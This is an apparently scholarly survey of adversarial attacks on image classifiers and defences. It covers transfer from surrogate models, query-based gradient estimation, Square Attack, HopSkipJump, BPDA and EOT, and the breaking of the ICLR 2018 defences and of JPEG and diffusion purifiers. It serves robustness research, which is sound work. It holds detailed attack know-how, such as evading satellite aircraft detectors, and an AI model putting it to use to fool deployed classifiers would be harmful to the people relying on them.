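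"Transferability in Machine Learning" (Papernot et al., 2016) reports a test of this kind of attack on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained from uploaded MNIST data, using only the returned labels. After 800 queries, FGSM examples made on a logistic regression surrogate had error rates of 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. Amazon's classifier got about 8% of ordinary test images wrong. The attack was easier because the epsilon was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very visible change, and because Amazon's service also turned out to use logistic regression. With a neural network surrogate and the same number of queries, the error rate at Amazon was 87.44%.

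The 800 queries are made only once. Papernot and colleagues used the Amazon surrogate to attack 10,000 images, which works out to one query for every 12.5 images. The query-based methods below need new queries for each image.

A surrogate can be useful even if it copies the target poorly. In the same study, neural networks trained to imitate a decision tree agreed with it on only 49% to 63% of test images, compared with 77% to 89% for the other targets, yet trees were among the models most vulnerable to transferred examples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies partly on luck, while one who trains it to imitate the target can improve the transfer rate with more effort.

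Failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, especially for targeted attacks, because the target may be vulnerable to different adversarial examples than the surrogate. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, untargeted examples transfer easily between large image classifiers but targeted ones transfer poorly.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can see the target's scores can measure the gradient directly. The central difference for pixel value $i$ is

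$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ changes only that value and $h$ is a small step. Each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 301,056. At 10 milliseconds a query, that is 50 minutes, and ten steps of PGD would need three million queries. With access to the model's internals, the same gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

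*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences practical by avoiding the full gradient. The attack estimates the derivative for 128 randomly chosen values at a time, using 256 queries, and updates only those values. For large images, it searches over a smaller perturbation, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to fit. Even at that size, estimating the full gradient would take 6,144 queries. The attack then moves to finer grids and concentrates on regions where earlier changes were largest. Chen and colleagues report that it was about as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and much more effective than attacking a surrogate.

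#### The step has to cross a rounding bin

Finite differences work on a classifier that rounds its input only if the step is large enough to change the rounded values. The classifier that rounds each pixel to one decimal place had a score with slopes of 2, −1 and 3 before rounding. At (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), a step of 0.0001 leaves every rounded pixel unchanged, so all six queries return the same score and the estimated gradient is zero. A step of 0.06 takes the first pixel to 0.56 and 0.44, which round to 0.6 and 0.4. The score differs by 0.4, and dividing by 0.12 gives a slope of 3.3. This is too large, but FGSM needs only the sign, which is correct. With a step of 0.1, the estimates are exactly 2, −1 and 3.

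The two queried values are certain to fall in different bins only if they are more than one bin width apart. This requires $2h$ to exceed the bin width for a central difference, and $h$ to exceed it for a one-sided difference, which compares $x$ with $x + h$. A smaller step sometimes crosses a bin edge by chance. For a pixel at a random position, a central difference with a step of 0.0001 crosses an edge about once in 500 tries, and then overestimates the slope by a factor of 500.

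The step size $h$ in a finite-difference attack matters for any service that accepts ordinary image files. Chen and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001 for pixels between 0 and 1, but one grey level of an 8-bit image is about 0.004. If the attacker had to save each query as an 8-bit file, rounding would make the two images in every pair identical, and the attack would estimate a gradient of zero even for an undefended network.

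Noise in the output also calls for a larger step. A central difference divides the noise by $2h$, so with $h$ at 0.0001, random noise of 0.001 in the loss becomes an error of about 7 in the estimated slope. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposes adding such noise as a defence. The noise sharply reduced the success of two query-based attacks, even when the attacker averaged repeated queries. But a white-box attacker defeated it by averaging a few samples, so the defence had not removed the adversarial examples.

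#### Random directions

Instead of measuring one pixel at a time, an attacker can change all of them at once in a random direction and see whether the loss rises. One of the attacks that Khan and colleagues tested does this using natural evolution strategies (NES), with the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

where each $u_j$ is a random vector from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the step. The attack passes the estimate to PGD. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is nearly the same method, except that each entry of $u_j$ is randomly +1 or −1.

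Estimating the gradient from $m$ random directions takes $2m$ queries whatever the size of the image, but the estimate is poor when $m$ is small. In the earlier linear example with 150,528 weights, where FGSM shifted the output by about 10.5, an estimate from 100 directions, or 200 queries, gets only about 51% of the signs right. A step based on that estimate still shifts the output by about 0.2 in the intended direction, while a random change shifts it by about 0.03 in either direction. With 1,000 directions, the shift is about 0.7. The attack works by repeating such steps many times.

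NES and SPSA behave differently on rounded inputs. SPSA moves every pixel by exactly $\sigma$, so if every pixel starts in the middle of its bin, either all leave their bins or none do. NES moves each pixel by a different amount, and a few cross an edge even when $\sigma$ is well below half a bin. With bins 0.1 wide and $\sigma = 0.02$, about 1% of pixels cross an edge.

### Searching without a gradient

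Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, sets the perturbation there to plus or minus epsilon in each colour channel, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the loss rises and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. Each attempt takes one query, so 5,000 attempts use about a sixtieth of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient by central differences on a 224 by 224 image.

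Because the changes are large, the search can step over flat regions where the gradient is zero. In the three-tree example, lowering the first pixel by 0.1 reduces the score from 3 to 1. The model still predicts the correct class, but the lower score shows that the change helped. The search needs these scores, because if the model returned only the class, the change would appear to have no effect.

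HopSkipJump works with the class alone. Far from a decision boundary, a label gives no information about which way to go, but at the boundary a tiny change can alter it. The attack therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as a photograph of something else, and works back towards the original:

1. It searches along the line between the two images, halving the interval with each query, until it reaches the boundary. Ten queries narrow the position by a factor of about a thousand.
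2. It adds small random changes there and records which ones give a wrong label. Averaging these directions, with a minus sign for those that give the correct label, estimates the direction that leads away from the correct class.
3. It takes a step in that direction and returns to step 1 from the new point.

The image is still misclassified at the end of each round, so the attack always produces an adversarial example, though the perturbation may be large. The evaluator measures whether the perturbation falls below epsilon before the queries run out. The decision-based attack that exposed the weakness of defensive distillation also starts from a misclassified image, but it moves along the decision boundary by trial and error, without estimating a direction.

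| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | the thresholds and leaves of every tree | none |
| Surrogate model | labels for training the surrogate | 800 in total in the Amazon test |
| Full central difference | scores | 301,056 per gradient at 224 by 224 |
| NES or SPSA | scores | two per random direction |
| Square Attack | scores | one per attempt |
| HopSkipJump | labels | about ten per boundary search, plus one per random change |

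#### A recent case with coloured patches

Finite differences need far fewer queries when the attacker has fewer values to vary. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attacks object detectors that find aircraft in satellite images, and it uses only the detectors' output. It places four plain coloured squares on each aircraft. The squares' positions and colours come to about 20 numbers, compared with 1.92 million values in an 800 by 800 colour image.

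The attack first slides a coloured square across the aircraft and records how much the detector's confidence changes at each position. This is a finite difference with a very large step. The attack then confines the squares to the most sensitive regions and improves their positions and colours by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and combines the better ones.

On 407 aircraft, the share that the detector missed was:

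| Detector | No attack | Search over the whole aircraft | Search in sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3u | 4.67% | 71.50% | 78.87% |
| YOLOv5u | 1.47% | 70.76% | 79.61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.93% | 95.09% | 88.21% |

Finding the sensitive regions helped the attack against the first two detectors but hurt it against the third, Faster R-CNN. Guo and colleagues suggest that this detector's final scores are a less reliable guide because an earlier stage, hidden from the attacker, proposes the regions to examine. The probing also takes many queries for each aircraft, so they combined the sensitive regions of 306 similar jets into a shared map. Using the map took far fewer queries and raised the rate for Faster R-CNN on those jets to 99.35%.

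The attack matched or beat two white-box attacks on most measures, but the methods used patches of different sizes, so the ranking is only approximate.

### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores its numbers at low precision, often 8 bits, to save memory and power. A binarised network uses one bit. Rounding only the weights leaves the input gradient usable, but rounding the values that pass between layers makes it zero. Training avoids this problem by treating the derivative of each rounding step as 1, and an attacker can do the same.

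*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey, warns that heavily quantised networks can appear to resist gradient attacks only because they lack usable gradients. It recommends attacking a full-precision surrogate instead, and claims that such attacks are often more successful against the quantised network than against an ordinary one.

Comparing direct and transferred attacks shows whether the gradient is at fault. If rounding has spoiled the gradient, adversarial examples made on the full-precision network should fool the quantised network clearly more often than a direct attack does. *AERIAL* (2026) makes this comparison for 8-bit networks that classify brain signals (EEG). For one network quantised after training, robust accuracy was 22.57% under direct attack and 22.78% under the transferred attack, compared with 22.83% for the full-precision network itself. The input gradients of the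 full-precision network and a version trained with rounding pointed in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.998). Weak gradients had not inflated the robustness of these networks, and the results show no sign of the extra vulnerability that the survey describes.

Eight bits allow 256 levels, so the rounded network stays close to the original. The evidence is less clear at lower precision. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) finds that 2-bit and 4-bit image classifiers keep higher accuracy than full-precision ones under small perturbations, but lose it faster as epsilon grows. It cites earlier work that attributes the advantage to distorted gradients. If that is the cause, at least part of the advantage comes from a weakened attack rather than a more robust model. But coarse rounding can also remove a small perturbation completely, which would be a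 real but limited benefit. The tests included AutoAttack, which doesn't rely entirely on gradients because it contains Square Attack. Low precision gave little protection against adversarial patches made on a 32-bit model, which transferred well at every precision.

### Spiking networks

The neurons of a spiking network build up a potential over time and emit a spike when it crosses a threshold. The spike is 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Training replaces it with a smooth curve that peaks at the threshold, called a surrogate gradient. (This is a stand-in for one derivative, whereas a surrogate model replaces the whole target.)

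The choice of curve strongly affects measured robustness. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that the common practice of attacking with the curve used in training can make a network seem more robust than it is. A curve that suits training may pass very little gradient to the pixels. The paper runs each attack with several curves in turn until one succeeds, which makes the attacks significantly stronger, and adds Square Attack as a check that uses no gradients. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the curve to each neuron's potential so that the gradient does not vanish. Robustness figures from a single training curve are probably too high, by an amount that varies between networks.

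This casts some doubt on the finding in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) that one type of undefended spiking network is about as robust as several networks with leading defences. The paper attributes this robustness to sparse input gradients, in which most entries are zero, and cites a theoretical result that links sparsity to lower vulnerability. It also checks the size of the gradients to rule out masking. But these are gradients of the stand-in curve, so their zeros may reflect the curve rather than the network, and a gradient of normal size can still point the wrong way. Attacking the network using other curves, or without gradients, would test its robustness more directly.

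### k-winners-take-all

Some networks lack useful gradients by design. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, a layer with values (2.0, 1.9, 0.3) outputs (2.0, 0, 0). If a small change to the image turns these values into (1.9, 2.0, 0.3), the output jumps to (0, 2.0, 0).

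Unlike rounding, this leaves a nonzero gradient that is correct at the point where it is computed. But that gradient holds only until the set of winners changes, and in a large network these changes are extremely close together. An FGSM step crosses many of them, so the gradient at the start of the step is almost useless for predicting the loss at the end. Xiao and colleagues reported better robustness than ordinary networks in every white-box test they ran, with or without adversarial training, and almost no overhead.

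*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) chose to re-examine this defence because it openly set out to mask gradients, which Athalye and colleagues had called a basic flaw. If it worked, gradient masking could be a sound defence after all. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that white-box attacks had already shown it to be vulnerable, using 400 steps of PGD with gradients estimated by averaging. Averaging over nearby points smooths out jumps in the loss and leaves its overall trend, much as a wider finite-difference step smooths out the effect of rounding.

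A model that is "not open to gradient attack" may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The tree ensembles in the MNIST comparison had input gradients of exactly zero, yet they could be fooled with smaller perturbations than any other model tested. When a library cannot run PGD on a model, the accurate entry in a results table is therefore "not tested".

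## Getting gradients past a non-differentiable step

An attacker who knows which step of a model blocks the gradient needs to replace only that step. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the original model forwards and replaces the blocking step with a smooth approximation only when computing derivatives.

### The identity as a stand-in

Many defences clean the image with a preprocessor $g$ before it reaches an ordinary classifier $f$. The chain rule splits the input gradient into two factors:

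$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

If $g$ rounds pixel values, its matrix of derivatives $J_g$ is zero and so is the product. But a preprocessor has to leave the picture recognisable, so $g(x)$ is usually close to $x$. The simplest form of BPDA therefore treats $g$ as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has the identity matrix as its derivative:

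$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In practice, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned one.

Treating the rounding step's slope as 1 is enough to fool the three-pixel classifier that rounds its input to one decimal place. At (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the attacker recovers the gradient of the version without rounding, and FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which the classifier gets wrong. The same substitution also helps with steps that have a derivative. The sine preprocessor's true slope of −5.3 reversed the sign of every gradient component, but the same perturbation fools that classifier once the attacker treats the slope as 1.

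Two functions can be close in value and have completely different derivatives, but this still works because an attack step covers some distance. If a preprocessor never moves a pixel by more than $c$, its average slope over a distance $h$ differs from 1 by at most $2c/h$. The sine preprocessor moves pixels by at most 0.01, so its average slope over a step of 0.1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever its derivative at the starting point. The guarantee weakens as the preprocessor's changes grow relative to epsilon.

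### A general stand-in, and thermometer encoding

The identity function can't replace some steps, because their output has a different form from their input. For these, BPDA needs a smooth function that approximates the non-differentiable step $f_i$. The attacker replaces $J_i$ in the product of derivatives with the derivative of this function. The other matrices stay the same, evaluated at the values that the real $f_i$ produced.

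Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the row is 1 if the pixel value is above $k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 is above the first six thresholds and becomes 1111110000. The code jumps from one row to the next as the pixel value changes, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The stand-in is

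$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The ceiling function rounds these numbers up and recovers the code, 1111110000. The original paper's formula uses the floor function instead, which rounds down and gives ten zeros for every pixel value, because the numbers are always below 1. The error doesn't affect the attack in principle, because the forward pass uses the real encoder. But an encoder built from the printed formula would give the classifier the same all-zero code for every image.

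The stand-in approximates the code only crudely. Its slope is 1 for the six entries below the pixel value and 0 for the four above it, so the attack adds up the effects of the entries that are already on and ignores the seventh, the first that would switch on if the pixel became brighter. BPDA still reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training to 1%. An earlier attack designed for thermometer codes had left the model at 50% with twice the epsilon (0.031, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1).

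### Why the real step stays in the forward pass

Using the differentiable stand-in on both the forward and backward passes would be simpler, but the attack would then succeed against the resulting smooth model, which is not the model in use.

If the attacker removes the rounding from the earlier rounding classifier altogether, the image (0.5, 0.36, 0.62) scores 0.4. Moving each pixel by 0.068 gives (0.432, 0.428, 0.552) and a score just below zero, so the attack appears to have succeeded and may stop. But the real classifier rounds this image to (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), scores it at 0.1 and still classifies it correctly. An attacker who runs the real rounding sees the score of 0.1 and continues. Once each pixel has moved by 0.1, the image rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and the classifier gets it wrong.

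A second reason is that the derivatives of a deep network's later layers depend on the values that reach them, so a smooth forward pass evaluates them at the wrong values. With thermometer encoding, the classifier would receive numbers such as 0.56 and 0.06, although it was trained on zeros and ones. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step in both passes was many times less effective against this defence and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model. Mistakes in applying BPDA can also make a defence look robust, as happened with Sabre.

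The price of an approximate gradient is more steps. The attacks in the study took between 100 and 10,000.

### Averaging over random steps

Against a randomised defence, a gradient from one run describes a model that the next run will not use. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead. If $t$ is the random transformation, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)), y)$$

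With a finite number of transformations, the expectation is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the individual gradients, as long as the probabilities don't depend on the image. The attacker draws $k$ new transformations at every step and averages their gradients. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of $k$, so ten draws reduce it to about a third of the noise from a single draw.

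One defence enlarges a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows 12,528 different results. An attacker can estimate the average gradient over these results from a sample. The defence's designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of transformations and called a much larger one "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Drawing new transformations at every step avoids this.

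Swapping the gradient and the expectation requires each $L(f(t(x)), y)$ to have no jumps. Suppose a defence adds uniform random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to each pixel and then rounds to one decimal place. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5 four times out of five and 0.6 otherwise, which averages exactly 0.52. The average output therefore has a slope of 1, but the slope in every run is zero, so averaging the gradients over more draws still gives zero. An attacker has to use BPDA within each run and EOT across the runs. In this example, using the identity for BPDA's backward pass gives the exact slope of the average.

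### Searching where the preprocessor changes nothing

Some preprocessors solve an optimisation problem for each image. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short vector $z$ into an image. It searches for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to the input, then passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. An attacker can differentiate through the whole search, but the gradients can vanish or explode.

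Reparameterisation avoids the search. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, with a differentiable $h$ chosen so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The preprocessor then has no effect on any image the attacker considers, and the attack only has to differentiate $f(h(z))$. For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice of $h$ is the generator. Athalye and colleagues minimised

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

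where $\ell$ falls as the classifier approaches a wrong answer, and $c$ sets its weight against closeness to the original. They found an adversarial example for every image in under a minute each. The perturbations were less than one and a half times the size needed without any defence.

These examples would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but not the real one. Its imperfect search slightly changes even the generator's own images, so $g(h(z))$ does not equal $h(z)$. Against the real defence, Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded less than half the time.

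### The defences of ICLR 2018

The main test of the three methods was on the nine defences mentioned earlier, which were all the defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. By Athalye and colleagues' count, the methods completely defeated six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN.

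| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | not given | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
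| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks on it were targeted, which makes the zero accuracy more impressive, and they produced the chosen label every time.

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective when its designers combined the two. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at the same epsilon, compared with the combined model's 30% in the table. The combined model had trained on examples from the earlier, weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

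The input transformations were the most direct test of BPDA and EOT. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* attributes their strength to their "non-differentiable nature" and "inherent randomness". Its two best methods delete random pixels and fill them in smoothly, or rebuild the image from patches of clean images. Both are random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT to attack them. They needed only EOT for cropping and rescaling, and only BPDA with the identity function for JPEG compression and colour reduction.

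Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in the network. Its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step, which is weak evidence about a randomized model. The new attack summed ten gradients per step. It also had to correct a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode.

A random model that gets an input wrong once might get it right on another try. Athalye and colleagues therefore repeated two of the tests, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still 0% with random resizing and stayed below 10% with activation pruning.

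The seventh case needed none of these methods. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far an input lies from its neighbours, and its designers proposed it for detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence. Their attempt to evade it had failed because the gradient moved the image towards its current neighbours, which changed as the image moved. An attack that ignored the detector and optimised for high-confidence misclassification reduced accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of those images as normal, almost the same share as for unaltered images.

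The two remaining defences used adversarial training without obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that either had claimed.

### Three stand-ins for JPEG

JPEG compression is the standard test case for BPDA because it is common, non-differentiable and easy to approximate in several ways. It splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. Fine patterns have larger divisors, so many of their strengths round to zero. Apart from the rounding, almost every step has a simple derivative.

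An attacker who uses the identity treats the whole procedure as if it returned its input, and so wastes part of the perturbation on fine detail that compression removes.

A differentiable JPEG keeps the other steps and smooths only the rounding. One common formula replaces $\mathrm{round}(c)$ with $\mathrm{round}(c) + (c - \mathrm{round}(c))^3$, whose slope is $3(c - \mathrm{round}(c))^2$. The slope is zero in the middle of a rounding bin and 0.75 at its edges. A faint pattern with a value near zero therefore passes back almost no gradient, and the attack mostly changes patterns whose values need only a small change to round differently. An image just compressed the same way starts in the middle of every bin, where the gradient is close to zero, so PGD needs a random start.

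*JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) adds a differentiable version of JPEG to the model under attack and uses several compression levels at once to produce images that survive more than one setting. The attack's success rate was up to 691 times that of an ordinary attack. This ratio is so large partly because the ordinary attack rarely worked. It can have succeeded on at most 0.14% of the images in that comparison.

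The attacker can also train a network to imitate the compressor and use its derivatives. This requires only pairs of images from before and after compression, so it works even if nobody has written a smooth version of the method. *Keep It Real* trained such a network on clean and noisy images and compared it with the other two stand-ins. The classifier was a ResNet-50 with 70.30% accuracy on unattacked, compressed ImageNet images, and epsilon was 4/255:

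| Gradient used for JPEG | PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the attack ignores the compression) | 10 | 65.68% |
| Identity | 10 | 18.70% |
| Differentiable JPEG | 10 | 8.72% |
| Learned network | 100 | 5.19% |
| Differentiable JPEG | 400 | 0.26% |

With equal steps, the differentiable JPEG clearly beat the identity. The learned network's apparent lead over the ten-step differentiable version may come entirely from its extra steps. The last two rows also come from smaller samples of images. Still, the choice of stand-in mattered much less than having one at all. (The learned network did fail against a diffusion purifier, whose output varied too much between runs.)

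Repeating the compression can make a model look much more robust than it is. *Keep It Real* compressed each image 50 times and attacked with an epsilon of 8/255. Accuracy was 69.92% without an attack, 67.92% when the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, and 7.10% when it differentiated through only one. A single round approximates all 50 well because compressing an image again changes it very little, and the shorter calculation gives a better gradient.

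### Preprocessors that are far from the identity

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, set out to break BPDA's premise. They looked for random, non-differentiable preprocessors that change the image a great deal without changing the classifier's answer. Their best combination applies a version of JPEG tuned to neural networks, then randomly stretches and squeezes parts of the image. It changed images about six times as much as the random pixel-deletion method above (a root-mean-square change per pixel value of 0.194, against 0.034), and the classifier kept 95% accuracy on images it normally gets right.

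In a test of the newer preprocessor with targeted attacks on 100 images, BPDA with the identity succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with over 90% against most of the older preprocessors. Adding EOT raised the success rate to 7%.

Distance from the original image alone doesn't explain this resistance. Random resizing changed the images even more, by 0.227, and also resisted BPDA, but it failed completely within 50 rounds once the attack included EOT. A preprocessor can change an image greatly and still have a derivative the attacker can use. For example, if a preprocessor turns each image into its negative and the classifier was trained on negatives, the identity stand-in gets every sign in the gradient wrong, but the attacker doesn't need a stand-in because the true derivative is −1. Resizing and stretching also have usable derivatives, which send each part of the gradient back to the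 pixel it came from.

A cruder attack by Qiu and colleagues confirms that adversarial examples existed. It ignored the compression, used EOT on the random stretching alone, and repeatedly tested the results against the full defence. It reached 50% success after 59 rounds and 90% after 7,424. They consider it impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours, but at that rate 59 rounds take about seven minutes. Compressing the image three times kept success below 50% even after 10,000 rounds. None of these attacks used a differentiable approximation of compression, which would be the natural next attempt.

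The perturbation limit may have been unusually favourable to the attacker. Qiu and colleagues took their ℓ2 limit of 0.05 from Athalye and colleagues, who give that number for the input transformations in their text but 0.005 in their summary table. The smaller number fits better with the relative size of 0.01 that they also report, since typical pixel values are around 0.5. If 0.05 is a misprint, the new defences faced perturbations ten times larger than the older defences did, which counts in favour of the new ones.

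*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked the premise more directly by mapping how different purifiers change a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG barely changed it, while diffusion purifiers, which rebuild the image with a generative model, made larger, structured changes. The identity should therefore suit filters and compression but not diffusion.

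Their attack results only partly agree. BPDA with EOT succeeded on 77.6% of images against a simple averaging filter, 54.2% against JPEG and 15.8% against DiffPure, a diffusion purifier. But it also succeeded on 64.0% against SSNI, another diffusion purifier. These figures depend on how well the adversarial examples transfer as well as on the quality of the stand-in, because Wang and colleagues generated every example on one separate diffusion purifier. With the same set-up but the purifier's real gradient in place of the identity, success rose to 82.2% against JPEG and 63.6% against DiffPure. The identity therefore gives a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, and a failed attack that uses it is poor evidence that they are robust.

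### Realistic compression

Newer compression methods use neural networks, and some of them invent plausible detail to replace what they discard. A reconstructed picture of a tree, for example, may have convincing leaves that differ from the original ones. *Keep It Real* calls compression realistic if the output looks like a natural image, whether or not it matches the input exactly, and finds that realistic compression is much harder to attack than ordinary compression.

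It also asks whether the cause is gradient masking, and the answer varies from one compression model to another. These are the accuracies with a ResNet-50 and an epsilon of 4/255:

| Compression model | No attack | Own gradient | Identity | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (not realistic) | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
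| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Attacking Hyperprior with its own gradient works no better than random noise and leaves accuracy unchanged, while a substitute gradient removes almost all of it. This is clearly gradient masking. In contrast, the strongest attacks on the realistic models use those models' own gradients, so missing gradients cannot be the main source of their resistance.

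CRDR gives the fairest comparison because a single network offers both levels of realism. After 400 steps of PGD with the same epsilon, accuracy was 7.68% at low realism and 19.22% at high realism. Part of that gap existed before the attack, since the low-realism version makes more mistakes on clean images. But those mistakes don't explain the whole gap, because of the images each version originally got right, about 17% were still classified correctly after the attack at low realism and 31% at high realism.

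The 35.88% in the table came from only ten steps, and the fall to 19.22% shows how much a short attack can overstate a defence's robustness. With an epsilon of 16/255, 400 steps brought the high-realism version down to 1.30%. *Keep It Real* takes this as a sign that the defence's robustness at smaller epsilons is genuine. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a gradient that finds large perturbations may still miss small ones.

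There are also signs of slight gradient masking. The loss around an image was about six times more uneven with CRDR than with the classifier alone, though no more uneven at high realism than at low. The strongest attack on the high-realism version used gradients from a less realistic setting of the same network. It reduced accuracy to 21.18% at an epsilon of 8/255, compared with 24.32% using gradients from the matching setting. At low realism, the matching setting worked best. This suggests that realism masks the gradient slightly, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

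Another apparent sign of masking came from comparing attacks with different numbers of steps. At 16/255, 100 steps with the learned stand-in left 7.98% accuracy, while ten steps with CRDR's own gradient left 13.93%. When CRDR's own gradient was also given 100 steps, accuracy fell to 2.54%.

Most of the resistance therefore seems to come from the compression itself, which limits the changes that can reach the classifier. *Keep It Real* notes that perturbations made against CRDR follow the edges and textures of the image instead of spreading evenly over it. The benefit doesn't carry over to classifiers that are already robust. When *Keep It Real* added CRDR to eleven leading robust ImageNet classifiers, every one became less accurate, with and without an attack.

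## Defences that are differentiable but expensive to differentiate

The identity function was a poor stand-in for diffusion purifiers in the last section. In principle, an attacker doesn't need a stand-in, because every step of a typical diffusion purifier has a derivative that standard software can compute. The difficulty is the number of steps. Wang and colleagues list eleven diffusion purifiers and note whether each is differentiable. For nine of them, instead of yes or no, they warn that computing the derivative tends to run out of memory.

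### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) uses one in a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to the input image, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's perturbation.

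For an image $x$ and random noise $n$, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, pixel values shrink to 95% of their size and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, several times larger than an epsilon of 8/255. Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the object. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, show a picture of a dog that the classifier takes for a frog after purification at a noise level of 100 but recognises at a level of 60.

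DiffPure removes the noise in many small steps. It uses 100 steps against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and each step runs the whole diffusion network and adds a little fresh noise.

### Memory and randomness

Backpropagation needs each layer's outputs, called activations, so the software stores them during the forward pass. A hundred denoising steps therefore need about a hundred times as much memory as one. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured this effect on an energy-based purifier, which repeatedly adjusts an image to lower a learned score and adds noise each time. The full defence takes 1,500 steps, but ordinary backpropagation exceeded the GPU's memory beyond 150, even with a single CIFAR-10 image.

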